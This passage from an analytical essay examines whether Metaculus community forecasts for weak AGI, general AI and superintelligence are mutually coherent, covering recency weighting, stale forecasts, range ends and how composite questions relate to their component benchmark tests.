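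Even if exactly the same people answer both questions, they may not have the same weights, because Metaculus ranks the forecasts on each question separately. Take two people who have answered date questions on both general AI and superintelligence. By some date, the optimist gives general AI 80% and superintelligence 75%, and the pessimist gives them 30% and 25%. With two forecasts, the formula gives about 60% of the weight to the newer one. If the pessimist was the last to update on general AI and the optimist was the last to update on superintelligence, then:

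- general AI is at (40% × 80%) + (60% × 30%) = 50%;
- superintelligence is at (60% × 75%) + (40% × 25%) = 55%.

The combined forecast for superintelligence is five points higher than the one for general AI. If both people reaffirmed the same forecasts in the opposite order, general AI would be at 60% and superintelligence at 45%, and the violation would disappear. In a crowd of 1,800, no single update matters this much, but a few dozen people who came from an optimistic blog post could have a similar effect if they answered only one of the questions.

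All these examples start with coherent forecasters, but community predictions can also be coherent when some of the forecasters aren't. If one person gives general AI a 30% chance and superintelligence 40%, and another gives them 50% and 10%, the averages are 40% and 25%. These averages pass the ordering test even though the first person's forecasts fail it.

### Old forecasts and dates that have passed

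A forecast of when an event will happen can become outdated without any news. If a forecaster gives the event a 25% chance of happening by the end of October, and October passes without it, they should move that 25% to later dates. If they don't update the forecast, it still assigns 25% to a period that has passed without the event.

The simplest example has a single forecaster. In a copy of Metaculus' *When Will The USDA Lift Their Ban on Mexican Livestock?* (2025) from 28 September 2025, the question was still open, but the lower quartile was 26 September. A quarter of the probability was on dates already past, and averaging could not have caused this with only one forecaster. The forecaster may have believed that the US Department of Agriculture had lifted the ban without Metaculus noticing, but a simpler explanation is that the forecaster had not updated the forecast.

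The same question arises on a larger scale with the lower quartile for weak AGI, which was 23 September 2026, a month before the date on the October copy of the list. If the text instead dates from July, as a search listing indicates, the quartile was still two months away and there is nothing to explain. The list also includes a question about when, if ever, a project toward AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes will begin. Its 91 forecasters had a lower quartile of 10 July 2026, which had already passed whether the list dates from July or October.

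If the October date is correct, the community gave just over a 25% chance that a weakly general system was already public. This could be a sensible opinion, because a system can qualify before anyone has tested it. People who are sure that an existing system qualifies could hold a quarter of the weight in the combined forecast, or everyone could think it 25% likely.

Metaculus's software also puts a little probability on past dates. According to Metaculus's *Scores FAQ*, the software adds a uniform layer to every continuous forecast, with a height of 0.01 on a scale where a flat forecast has a height of 1. This spreads about 1% of the probability over the entire range, so it can't explain a quarter.

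Stale forecasts could explain some of the rest, but probably not all of it. If the stale forecasts had on average half their probability on past dates, they would need about half the total weight to account for the 25%. By the formula, that would mean only about 60 of 1,800 people had forecast recently enough not to be stale. It seems more likely that a fair number of active forecasters think some system already qualifies. The full distribution would help settle this, since those people should put their probability near the release dates of particular models, while stale forecasts should be spread more smoothly over the past months.

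The headline date depends on which explanation is right. If all of that probability were stale, the corrected median would be the midpoint of the distribution after removing its first 25%, which is the 62.5th percentile of the original. This lies between the displayed median of September 2027 and the upper quartile of November 2029, probably in 2028. If the probability comes from people who think weak AGI is already here, September 2027 needs no correction.

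Stale forecasts can also break the ordering condition. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives general AI a 30% chance by 2030 and superintelligence 20%. In June, after a surprising new model comes out, they raise their estimates to 50% and 40% but update only the superintelligence question. The site then shows their forecasts as 30% for general AI and 40% for superintelligence, which is incoherent even though their beliefs were coherent in both January and June.

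Whole communities may also respond to news at different speeds. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether a change in the community prediction tends to be followed by another in the same direction, as would happen if people reacted slowly. On questions with few predictions, changes more often partly reversed, which the author attributes to noise. On the largest questions, changes had a slight tendency to continue in the same direction, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 by the author's rough reading of the chart. The effect is weak, but it suggests that the large date questions might lag a little behind the news while the smaller gap question fluctuates.

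### Withdrawn and expired forecasts

In early 2025, Metaculus announced that people could withdraw a forecast they no longer wanted to update (Metaculus, 2025). A withdrawn forecast stops counting from then on, but the history of the community prediction doesn't change.

The FAQ has an example with three forecasters on a yes/no question, which leaves out the recency weights. Alex says 80% throughout. Bailey says 60% and withdraws after the third day. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The community prediction goes from 70% to 60% and then to 50%, although nobody changes their forecast. If a linked question had kept all three forecasters, its community prediction would not have moved on the fourth day, and a reader comparing the two might look for news to explain the difference.

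Forecasts can also expire. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed since the forecaster last updated or reaffirmed it. It emails a reminder first, and users can change the percentage in their settings. The feature has drawn much discussion and perhaps controversy. A post of 18 June 2025 about changes to it has 70 comments, more than any other post listed on Metaculus' *News* page.

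Expiry is much less effective at removing stale forecasts from long-range questions than from short ones. A forecast lasts about five weeks on a question that stays open for a year but five years on one that stays open for 50, and a five-year-old forecast about AGI is close to worthless. Expiry could also make the crowds on linked questions increasingly different. Someone who answers a 20-year question and a 40-year question on the same day and never returns will drop out of the first after two years but stay in the second for four.

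Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that lets people resubmit an old forecast they still agree with. This keeps the forecast active, but it also moves it to the top of the ranking and gives it the largest weight. Reaffirming a forecast can therefore move the community prediction even though it adds no new opinion.

### Where the date range ends

A date question on Metaculus covers a fixed range, and each end is either open or closed. If the upper end is open, forecasters can put some of their probability on dates after the range. If it is closed, they have to put all of their probability inside the range.

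A closed end distorts the forecast of anyone who thinks the event may never happen, because the cumulative probability has to reach 100% by the final date. Suppose somebody gives general AI an 80% chance by 2100 and superintelligence 70%. If the general AI question has an open end at 2100, they can enter 80%. But if the superintelligence question has a closed end at 2100, they have to enter 100%, so their coherent beliefs appear as a forecast that superintelligence is 20 points more likely than general AI by then.

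An open end avoids this but loses some detail, because "2150" and "never" both count as "later than this". Two people with very different views of the far future can therefore have identical forecasts, and a median or quartile beyond the end of the range has no date. When linked questions have different ranges, a fair comparison has to stop at the earlier end date. If a question has a closed end, the comparison should probably stop well before that, because people who doubt the event will ever happen have to put their leftover probability somewhere within the range.

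## The gap between AGI and superintelligence on Metaculus

For years, Metaculus's forecast of the time between weak AGI and superintelligence has looked too short, though by varying amounts. The table lists the medians for weak AGI, general AI, the gap and the oracle question, which covers the time from weak AGI to a superintelligence that only answers questions. Superintelligence should arrive no earlier than general AI, so if the medians are compared directly, each gap forecast should be at least as large as the number to its left.

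| Date of figures | Weak AGI | General AI | Months between those medians | Gap question (months) | Oracle question (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2024 | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 | – |
| September 2024 | 13 April 2028 | – | – | 48 | 20.8 |
| Late 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | 57 | 42.2 | 19.7 |
| Early 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 40 | – | 19.1 |
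| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | – | 29.9 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 | 22.4 |
| October 2026 (or July) | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 | – |

The top row comes from *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, probably from around the start of 2024. One reply mentions markets that wrongly predicted Russia would take Kyiv, so the discussion dates from 2022 or later. Metaculus displayed the September 2024 figures beside two other questions, Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* and uganda's *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*. All four medians for late 2024 appear in a single copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

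In the four rows with all three forecasts, the forecast gap is shorter than the time between the two medians by 32, 15, 35 and 10 months. The mismatch may have disappeared briefly in early 2025. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI moved from January 2032 to April 2030. The weak AGI median had also moved earlier, to December 2026, which left the two about 40 months apart. The gap forecast had been 42.2 months in November 2024, so if it hadn't changed by February, it roughly matched the medians. By July 2025 it had fallen to 29.9 months.

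The mismatch was back by the end of October 2025, when a copy of the weak AGI question (Anthony, 2020) showed the weak AGI and general AI medians 68 months apart. It has since shrunk, mostly because the general AI median moved 31 months earlier. Over the same year, the weak AGI median moved by only six weeks and the forecast gap between AGI and superintelligence by five months.

People had noticed the problem before the LessWrong post. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a forum discussion probably from about 2023, one participant was confused that Metaculus forecasts put general AI in 2038, 11 years after weak AI, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. Another replied that this was an inconsistency that people had already pointed out at least twice.

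### Testing the 2026 forecasts

One reply on LessWrong offered the explanation that the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. The quartiles in the 2026 Metaculus list make it possible to check how much this explains.

| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
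| Months between those dates | 18 | 38 | 83 |
| Gap question (months) | 8.45 | 28.1 | 117 |

If both milestones always arrive at the same percentile of their respective forecasts, and probability is spread evenly between neighboring quartiles, the gap between general AI and superintelligence grows steadily from 18 months at the lower quartile to 38 at the median and 83 at the upper quartile. The median gap is then 38 months, so a median of 28.1 months would be impossible under these assumptions.

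A wait of 28.1 months is about halfway between the lower quartile (18 months) and the median (38 months) for general AI, so the probability that general AI would follow weak AGI within that time is about 37.5%. The probability for superintelligence could be no higher, but the Metaculus forecast is 50%, so the forecasts would be incoherent by about 12.5 percentage points. The upper quartiles would not conflict, because the 117 months for superintelligence is longer than the 83 months for general AI.

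Nothing obliges the dates to keep the same rank, however. The Makarov bound allows for any relationship between them, and for a wait of 28.1 months it works out as follows:

1. Weak AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by 1 November 2029.
2. Adding 28.1 months gives 4 March 2032.
3. That date is 15.9 months into the 71.3 months between general AI's median and its upper quartile. With evenly spread probability, general AI has a 50% + (15.9 ÷ 71.3 × 25%) = 55.6% chance of arriving by then.
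4. At least 75% − 55.6% = 19.4% of futures must therefore have a wait of more than 28.1 months.
5. At most 80.6% can have a shorter one.

Starting from the weak AGI median instead gives a looser limit of 92%, and starting from its lower quartile gives no limit. A 50% chance of superintelligence within 28.1 months is well below the 80.6% limit, so this test shows no contradiction.

The even spread is an assumption, but the test would pass with any other shape. The bound could fall below 50% only if weak AGI's probability at some date were more than 50 points above general AI's probability 28.1 months later. Weak AGI doesn't pass 50% until September 2027, and by 28.1 months after that, general AI is above 25%. Weak AGI doesn't pass 75% until November 2029, and by 28.1 months after that, general AI is above 50%. The lead therefore can't exceed 50 points.

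Passing the Makarov bound doesn't prove that three forecasts are coherent. A set of four equally likely futures does prove it for the nine quartiles and medians:

| Weak AGI | General AI | Superintelligence | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | January 2037 | June 2037 | 132 |
| March 2027 | January 2028 | March 2030 | 36 |
| June 2028 | January 2030 | June 2030 | 24 |
| January 2033 | March 2033 | July 2033 | 6 |

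For weak AGI, general AI and the gap, each future falls in a different quarter of the Metaculus forecast, so the probability below each quartile is correct. The milestones also arrive in the right order in every row. The same pattern fits the October 2025 quartiles, even though the medians were much further apart. The published quartiles and medians therefore don't conflict, though Metaculus's full curves contain more detail and still might.

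### Whether forecasters could mean this

These futures are coherent, but it is hard to believe that a crowd would expect them after careful thought. In them, the earlier weak AGI arrives, the longer the gap before superintelligence. Most people would probably expect the reverse, because fast progress to weak AGI suggests that the next steps will be fast too.

An intermediate case is that the dates of weak AGI and general AI are independent. With reasonable guesses about the tails of both distributions, the chance that general AI arrives no later than 28.1 months after weak AGI is then around 48%. That is close to the 50% on the gap question, but general AI arrives before weak AGI in nearly a third of these futures. The question's wording permits that order, but few forecasters can expect it that often. The match also requires superintelligence to arrive almost immediately after general AI,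 since any delay would lower the 48%.

One decent reason to expect a short gap after a late weak AGI is that the weak AGI tests include an old Atari game that developers may not care about. If nobody builds a system for it or tests one on it until 2033, that year's AI may already be close to superintelligence. Conversely, someone who thinks a system from 2026 already qualifies as weak AGI could reasonably expect a long gap. Forecasters who worry a lot about such technicalities could hold beliefs like those in the four futures.

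The history of the forecasts suggests that most of them think differently. The table of medians has six rows with both a weak AGI date and a gap, and from each row to the next the two figures moved in the same direction. For example, from September 2024 to July 2025 weak AGI moved from April 2028 to May 2027 and the gap fell from 48 months to 29.9, and both had risen again by October. Good news about AI seems to make forecasters shorten both estimates. Five changes are not many, and changes in a crowd's opinion over time aren't the same as the link between dates in one person's forecast. But this is the pattern to expect from people who associate early arrival with a short gap, and for them the 2026 figures are incoherent by roughly the 12.5 points calculated above.

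The mean of the gap forecast is more than three times its median. In July 2025, the community gave a 12.1% chance to a gap of more than 600 months. The median was 29.9 months, but the mean was at least 97 months, even counting each part of the forecast at the shortest gap it could represent. The forecast therefore gives a substantial chance to a slow path to superintelligence, although the mean dates for weak and general AI would probably also be further apart than their medians.

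### Uncorrected errors and forgotten forecasts

Another theory in the LessWrong discussion was that Metaculus has too few users, with too little motivation, to correct an exploitable mistake. Because Metaculus has no trading, a user can exploit a mistake only by entering a better forecast and waiting for the score. The gap question stays open until 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200.

Low effort would help explain why the mismatch has lasted. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* suggests that most forecasters on one set of animal welfare questions only skimmed and slightly adjusted the existing community forecast. If people do the same on the gap question, they will start from 28 months and perhaps move to 25 or 32 without looking at the dates on the other pages. But carelessness alone should sometimes make the gap forecast too long, and in all four complete rows of the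 table it is shorter than the difference between the forecast dates, so something else is probably shortening it.

Another reply pointed out that people forget to update their forecasts. Automatic expiry can't have helped much, because by default a forecast lasts for 10% of the question's lifetime. The gap question is open from December 2021 to January 2150, so that limit is almost 13 years, and no forecast would expire before late 2034. The limit is 18 years on the weak AGI question, which closes in 2200.

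Forgotten forecasts could account for the whole mismatch in 2026, but only under generous assumptions. If the list dates from October, removing the quarter of the weak AGI forecast that was on past dates would move its median to about October 2028, 25 months before the general AI median, and the 28.1-month gap would no longer look inconsistent. But some of the general AI forecast must be on past dates too, and each percentage point removed from it makes that median about six weeks later. Removing two points would bring the difference to 28 months, and removing more would bring the mismatch back.

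Forgotten forecasts explain the mismatch less well for October 2025. The lower quartile for weak AGI was then 9 April 2026, more than five months away, so less than a quarter of the forecast could be out of date. Even removing a full quarter would leave the medians 47 months apart, well above the 32.8 months on the gap question. Forgotten forecasts probably add to the mismatch without being its main cause.

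### Different forecasters

The same discussion raised the possibility that different people answer the questions and have different ideas about AI. For this to explain the 2026 figures under the same-rank assumption, forecasters on the gap question would have to be 12.5 points more confident than those on the general AI question that general AI will follow weak AGI within 28.1 months. They would have to be even more confident if they expect any delay between general AI and superintelligence. Such a difference is plausible if the gap question attracts optimists.

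The changes in the forecasts over the past year fit this explanation fairly well. The general AI median moved 31 months earlier, while the gap question gained only 25 forecasters, from 332 to 357, and its median fell by less than five months. The forecasters who moved the general AI median may not have visited the gap question. But someone who answered both could also have changed one forecast much more than the other. If, for example, robots improved faster than expected, general AI would come sooner by Metaculus's definition, while the hardest parts of superintelligence would be no nearer.

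The required difference is larger for October 2025. Under the same assumptions, general AI would have followed weak AGI within 32.8 months in only about 27% of futures, so the gap question's forecasters would have to be at least 23 percentage points more optimistic. That is possible for a few hundred self-selected people, especially when the newest forecasts carry so much weight, but such a large difference is less likely to come only from having different forecasters.

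### What forecasters mean by weak AGI

The LessWrong post's author couldn't tell which definition of weak AGI the gap question uses. Forecasters may be unsure too, and many may never check. The title reads "After a (weak) AGI is created", and someone skimming it could easily overlook the bracketed "weak" and measure the gap from the arrival of full AGI. The participant in the older discussion who described superintelligence as arriving ten months after "the first AGI" seems to have read it that way.

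The conflict disappears if forecasters start counting when a system passes the general AI tests, because their answer then measures the time from general AI to superintelligence, and the date of general AI puts no lower limit on it. In 2026, it would also be roughly enough for them to start counting at a standard that AI will typically reach ten months after the formal weak AGI tests. In October 2025, that delay would have had to be about 35 months, which is halfway to the general AI median.

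The forecast for short gaps also suggests a stronger reading of AGI. The 2026 list has a 25% chance that superintelligence will follow within 8.45 months. That is a high probability for so short a gap between a system that can do school mathematics and finish *Montezuma's Revenge* and one that matches the best surgeons, footballers and physicists. It makes much more sense as a forecast of what happens after an AI can do the work of an AI researcher, when many people expect progress to accelerate.

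This evidence isn't conclusive, because a forecaster who applies the formal tests and expects the Atari game to delay weak AGI would also give a short gap substantial probability. A question on the time from general AI to superintelligence, using the same definitions, would help show which reading forecasters use. Those who follow the formal criteria should give it a clearly shorter answer than the gap question, while those who read "weak AGI" as AGI would give nearly the same answer to both.

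People may also simplify the definition of superintelligence. *Forecasting AGI* notes that an AI able to do every purely intellectual task might exist before any system meets the robotics requirement for general AI. Someone who thinks of superintelligence as purely intellectual, and forgets that the definition includes cookery and sport, could coherently expect it before general AI, but they would be answering something close to the oracle question.

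The loophole for a superintelligence that its developer keeps secret is a weaker explanation. In September 2024, the median forecast on uganda's question was that historians would conclude the first AGI came online 1,207 hours, or about 50 days, before it became publicly known. The upper quartile was about seven months. Forecasters therefore considered a delay long enough to cover the ten-month mismatch in 2026 possible but unlikely.

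### Comparison with the oracle question

The gap and oracle questions both measure time from weak AGI, so the ordering condition applies to them without any assumptions about how the dates are related. If an oracle must arrive no later than full superintelligence, each percentile of the oracle forecast should be no higher than the same percentile of the gap forecast.

| Months after weak AGI | 25% | 50% | 75% |
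|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, late 2024 | 4.47 | 19.7 | 119 |
| Superintelligence, November 2024 | 12.1 | 42.2 | 142 |
| Oracle, early 2025 | 4.99 | 19.1 | 97.8 |
| Superintelligence, July 2025 | 8.15 | 29.9 | 120 |
| Oracle, October 2025 | 5.02 | 22.4 | 159 |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | 9.46 | 32.8 | 135 |

The medians and lower quartiles are in the right order every time. The upper quartiles were too in late 2024 and the first half of 2025, although those 2025 figures are from dates several months apart. But in October 2025 the community gave superintelligence a 75% chance of arriving within 135 months, and gave the oracle the same chance only within 159 months. Interpolating between the oracle's median and upper quartile puts its chance of arriving within 135 months at 71–73%, so the violation is two to four percentage points.

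A violation this small could come from a few people. The oracle question had 240 forecasters, and under Metaculus's weighting the newest 20 or so forecasts carry half the weight. Its upper quartile had been 97.8 months earlier in the year, when there were 233 forecasters. Its median was 21.2 months with 239 forecasters and 22.4 with 240, so it too can move noticeably when very few people join. Some forecasters may also expect an oracle to give answers beyond any human's, so it could arrive later.

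On Haifisch's question, which asks directly about the order, 149 forecasters gave a 77% chance in September 2024 that an oracle superintelligence would come before a general one. This is consistent with the late 2024 forecasts in the table, which imply only that the chance is at least about 15–19%. The other 23% could reflect an expectation that both milestones will arrive together, since a general superintelligence could answer questions as well as an oracle could.

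The oracle forecasts also help to test whether people forget the physical tasks in the definition of superintelligence. If everybody did, the median forecasts for the oracle and for full superintelligence should be about the same. In September 2024 they were 27 months apart, so forecasters evidently thought full superintelligence required a good deal more. By October 2025 the difference was only about ten months. Forecasters may have come to expect robots to catch up quickly once AI is good enough at everything else, or the newer participants on the gap question may be thinking mainly about intellectual work.

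## Composite AGI questions and their component tests

The weak AGI and general AI questions are composites that each resolve only when every one of a set of criteria is met. Metaculus also has separate questions on most of those criteria, or on something close to them, so we can compare its forecast for each composite with its forecasts for the parts.

### What the parts imply about the whole

A composite question resolves no earlier than the latest of its component dates. If AI systems pass three tests in 2025 and the fourth in 2034, the composite resolves in 2034 at the earliest. The requirement for one unified system can delay resolution further, because a different specialist program might have passed each test.

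For any given date, let F_i be the probability that AI has met criterion i by then, and F the probability that it has met all n criteria. Then:

max(0, ΣF_i − (n − 1)) ≤ F ≤ min F_i

The ordering condition sets the upper limit on the composite's probability, since AI can't meet all the criteria without meeting the least likely one. The lower limit comes from adding up the criteria's chances of failure. Suppose three criteria each have a 90% chance of being met by some date and the fourth has a 50% chance. If no two failures happen together, the chances of failure add up to 10% + 10% + 10% + 50% = 80%, which leaves the composite with a 20% chance. If the easier criteria fail only when the hardest one does, the composite has a 50% chance. If all four are independent, it has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 36% chance. For AI tests, the composite's chance is probably between 36% and 50%, since fast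 progress in AI would help with all of them.

The rule about a unified system removes the lower limit, because specialist programs could be certain to pass all four tests while no single system ever does. The upper limit still holds, so a coherent composite forecast can be later than its parts by any amount, but its median and quartiles can't be earlier than the corresponding ones for any of its parts.

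The upper limit applies to the criterion as written, and few standalone questions match that wording exactly. If a standalone question is stricter, the composite could reasonably resolve first.

### The weak AGI tests

By late 2026, AI had in substance met two of the four weak AGI criteria, the Winograd schemas and the SAT mathematics. The question remains open because of the other two, the chatbot test and *Montezuma's Revenge*, which may be unmet only because nobody has run a qualifying test.

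The Winograd criterion was already out of date when the weak AGI question opened in January 2020. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues) reports that several systems had scored above 90% by 2019, though one could still argue about whether they did so on a "robust" version. The weak AGI criteria link to *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (Anthony, 2018), a Metaculus question about the top score in a contest. Users forecast 88.7%, but Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, as it had already done with its *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016).

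Metaculus seems to have no question on SAT mathematics. Its closest question is *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, which covers competition problems. The best score was 69.6% in 2023, and the median forecast for 2025 was 97.2%. A system that scored that high should have little trouble with the SAT's math section, but the criterion's limit on SAT exams in the training data could still disqualify it. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* doubted that any developer would remove SAT questions from a training run to satisfy Metaculus.

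The chatbot criterion refers to a contest that no longer exists. The last contest listed in *Loebner Prize Archives* (2019), from AISB, the society that organised the prize, was in September 2019, when the chatbot Mitsuku won for the fourth year running. According to Wikipedia's *Loebner Prize*, that contest had no panel of judges and no human competitors, and the prize was reportedly defunct by 2020. Metaculus nevertheless opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) in September 2021. Five people answered, with a median forecast of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous within five weeks.

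The criterion can still be met now that the prize has ended, because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the silver medal, but somebody else would have to hold one. The criteria link to Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which stood at 60% in December 2024, when it had closed but not yet resolved. In the same week, the quartiles on Anthony's weak AGI question implied about a 28% chance by the start of 2026 and 44% by the end. The composite's probability was therefore lower than its component's on either reading of "by 2026".

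Specialist programs mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* describes one that found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally all of them. Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* describes another that reliably finishes the entire game. Neither program could also hold a conversation or take an exam, so neither satisfies a composite question that requires one system to pass every test.

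A lab could probably train a general system to play the game, but it has little reason to. Manifold has a similar question about a collection of games and other tasks, *Will a single model achieve superhuman performance on all OpenAI gym environments*. In the comments, one trader guessed that a lab could train a single model to beat them all, but put the chance of a lab actually training on all of them at about 20%.

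The weak AGI criteria link their Montezuma's Revenge test to Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), which closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. A newer question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes of play instead of 100 hours. Its median has kept moving later, from July 2025 as of December 2024, to February 2026 as of August 2025, to 29 April 2026 as of November 2025. Each time, forecasters expected success in about six or seven months.

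### The general AI tests

The general AI question remains open because of its Turing test and model car criteria. AI has met the exam criterion as Metaculus now words it, and could probably meet the programming one.

TAAFT's *MMLU*, a table of scores on an AI directory, lists GPT-4.1 at 90.2% on the exam and labels the benchmark saturated and possibly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. That score satisfies the current wording, though perhaps not the older 75% rule for every subject. The standalone question, Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), was still open on 26 August 2025, eight days after its median date.

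The closest question to the APPS programming criterion is Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* coding problems, which has harder problems but a lower pass mark. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark introductory problems* (2022) covers the easiest problems. It closed in September 2025 and was due to resolve that December, but was still unresolved in June 2026. Perhaps developers have stopped publishing APPS scores now that they compete on harder benchmarks. If so, a system could have the required skill without a published score to prove it.

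No standalone question covers the model car. Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* sounds much easier. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* may be closer in difficulty, but it also requires the robots to be on sale, and only 19 people had answered it by June 2026. Another possible comparison is Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece* LEGO set and build it from the manual. In March 2026, its prices added up to 45% by the end of 2028 and 57% by the end of 2029, but very little money was at stake. The robot must be humanoid and succeed in one continuous attempt, while the general AI question allows any suitable hardware.

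The closest match for any criterion is Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In October 2025, its median was 10 May 2029, and its quartiles implied about a 54% chance of a pass by the end of that year. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is about a long-running bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and forecasters gave the AI an 85% chance. The rules aren't identical, but 31 points is a big gap between two demanding Turing tests with the same deadline. The questions had 175 and 525 forecasters, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

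The general AI test also includes audio files. Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*, a market on a *Forbes* writer's prediction for 2025, resolved "no" in December 2025. Responding to audio files is probably easier than conversing in live speech, so this is only weak evidence that AI systems will have difficulty with the audio.

The table compares the standalone forecasts with the composite forecasts from about the same time. Dates in brackets are those of the figures.

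| Standalone question | Its median | Composite median | Difference from the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 27 July 2025 (Dec 2024) | Weak AGI: 30 May 2027 (Dec 2024) | Stricter: 30 minutes of play, not 100 hours |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 29 April 2026 (Nov 2025) | Weak AGI: 17 October 2027 (Oct 2025) | As above |
| MMLU exam | 4 August 2025 (winter 2024–25) | General AI: April 2030 or later (winter 2024–25) | May keep the older 75% rule |
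| APPS programming | 18 March 2027 (winter 2024–25) | General AI: April 2030 or later (winter 2024–25) | Harder problems, lower pass mark |
| LEGO building | 18 September 2026 (Dec 2024) | General AI: January 2032 (Dec 2024) | Probably much easier than the car |
| Long Turing test | 10 May 2029 (Oct 2025) | General AI: June 2033 (Oct 2025) | Close match |
| Building a PC | 13 August 2030 (June 2026) | General AI: February 2033 (June 2026) | Different object; robots must be on sale |

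### Whether the composite dates are too early

Every composite median in the table is later than the component median beside it, so none breaks the upper limit. The latest forecast comes closest. The Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033 in June 2026, but it is 8 November 2030 in the most recent copy of the site's question list, only three months after the June median for building a PC.

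If the PC forecast hasn't changed, robots have just over a 50% chance of managing the PC by 8 November 2030. The October 2025 forecast for the Turing test implies about a 58% chance by the same date. If the two were independent, AI would have only about a 30% chance of doing both. The composite's 50% is coherent only if, in nearly every future where robots manage the PC by then, a single system also passes all the other tests. That seems too confident, although both component forecasts are older and their dates have probably moved earlier since.

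The forecast for a composite question can also be too early because the forecasts for its component tests are too early. In spring 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median forecast for weak AGI was January 2026. That date has passed and the question is still open. One missed median is little evidence of a mistake, since even well-calibrated medians should be too early about half the time, but the repeated slips on *Montezuma's Revenge* suggest a more persistent mistake.

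### Neglecting the hardest test

If forecasters thought mainly about the tests that AI is good at and forgot the hardest one, the composite's forecast date would tend to be earlier than that of its hardest component. The table has no example of this. The median date for weak AGI was 22 months after the median for *Montezuma's Revenge* in December 2024 and about 18 months after it in autumn 2025, even though the standalone question about the game is stricter than the composite's version. That gap leaves a fair amount of time for the other tests and for the unified system requirement, which has no question of its own.

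The forecast dates for the game have slipped, which suggests that forecasters remember the test but misjudge when someone will pass it. This is surprising given their record on other benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks. If forecasters made only that error, the composite dates should be too late.

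The Metaculus community's forecasts of AI benchmarks have varied in accuracy. On MATH, the best score in 2023 was 69.6%, below the community's lower quartile of 70.7%. On MMLU, the question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* had a median of 86.6% for 2023, and the result was 86.4%. Labs competed on both benchmarks and reported their scores, but the date for *Montezuma's Revenge* depends at least as much on whether a lab tries as on AI's abilities. Forecasters who extrapolate from those abilities will therefore tend to predict too early a date.

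### Forecasting the label instead of the fine print

Forecasters might also answer based on the title and their general idea of "AGI", without reading the criteria. The history of the general AI question gives this some support. Its median moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 between spring 2022 and spring 2023, probably because of advances in language models, according to The Decoder. Those advances had little direct effect on whether a robot could assemble a model car. Some forecasters may have expected language models to speed up robotics, but a shift of about 26 years seems more likely to reflect a changed view of AI as a whole.

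The "key factors" that Metaculus users attach to a question are more direct evidence. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the general AI page shows eight. A Chinese war with Taiwan has the most votes, with 84, followed by strong US regulation of AI companies, with 52. The rest include funding, power supplies and long chains of agent actions. None mentions the car, the Turing test or either benchmark. On the question about building a PC, the first factor is the difficulty of millimetre-scale work with several parts at once. Careful readers of the general AI criteria might also list a war over Taiwan, since it could delay progress on all of them, but they would probably include at least one factor about robots.

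Even people who follow these questions closely can mix up the criteria. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, lists a two-hour Turing test as one of the weak AGI criteria, but that test is part of the general AI question.

Some forecasters do read the details. On Manifold's weak AGI market, one trader bet Ṁ500 on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Another claimed that AI had passed everything except the Turing test and unification, and someone replied that it had not solved *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required standard. People who comment are probably more careful than average, though, so these examples don't show how many others read the details.

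The label theory can also predict dates that are too late. Manifold's market on whether the general AI question is "too weak" will resolve "yes" if its creator finds it absurd to call the winning system AGI. As a rough guide, the creator asks whether any fundamental limitation would stop the system from running a company or developing medicines. If a system must do more to earn the label than to pass the tests, as the market's price of 76% implies, people who forecast the label will give dates that are too late. Their dates will be too early only if their idea of AGI is easier to meet than the criteria, for instance because it doesn't require robotics.

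### Expecting a lenient resolution

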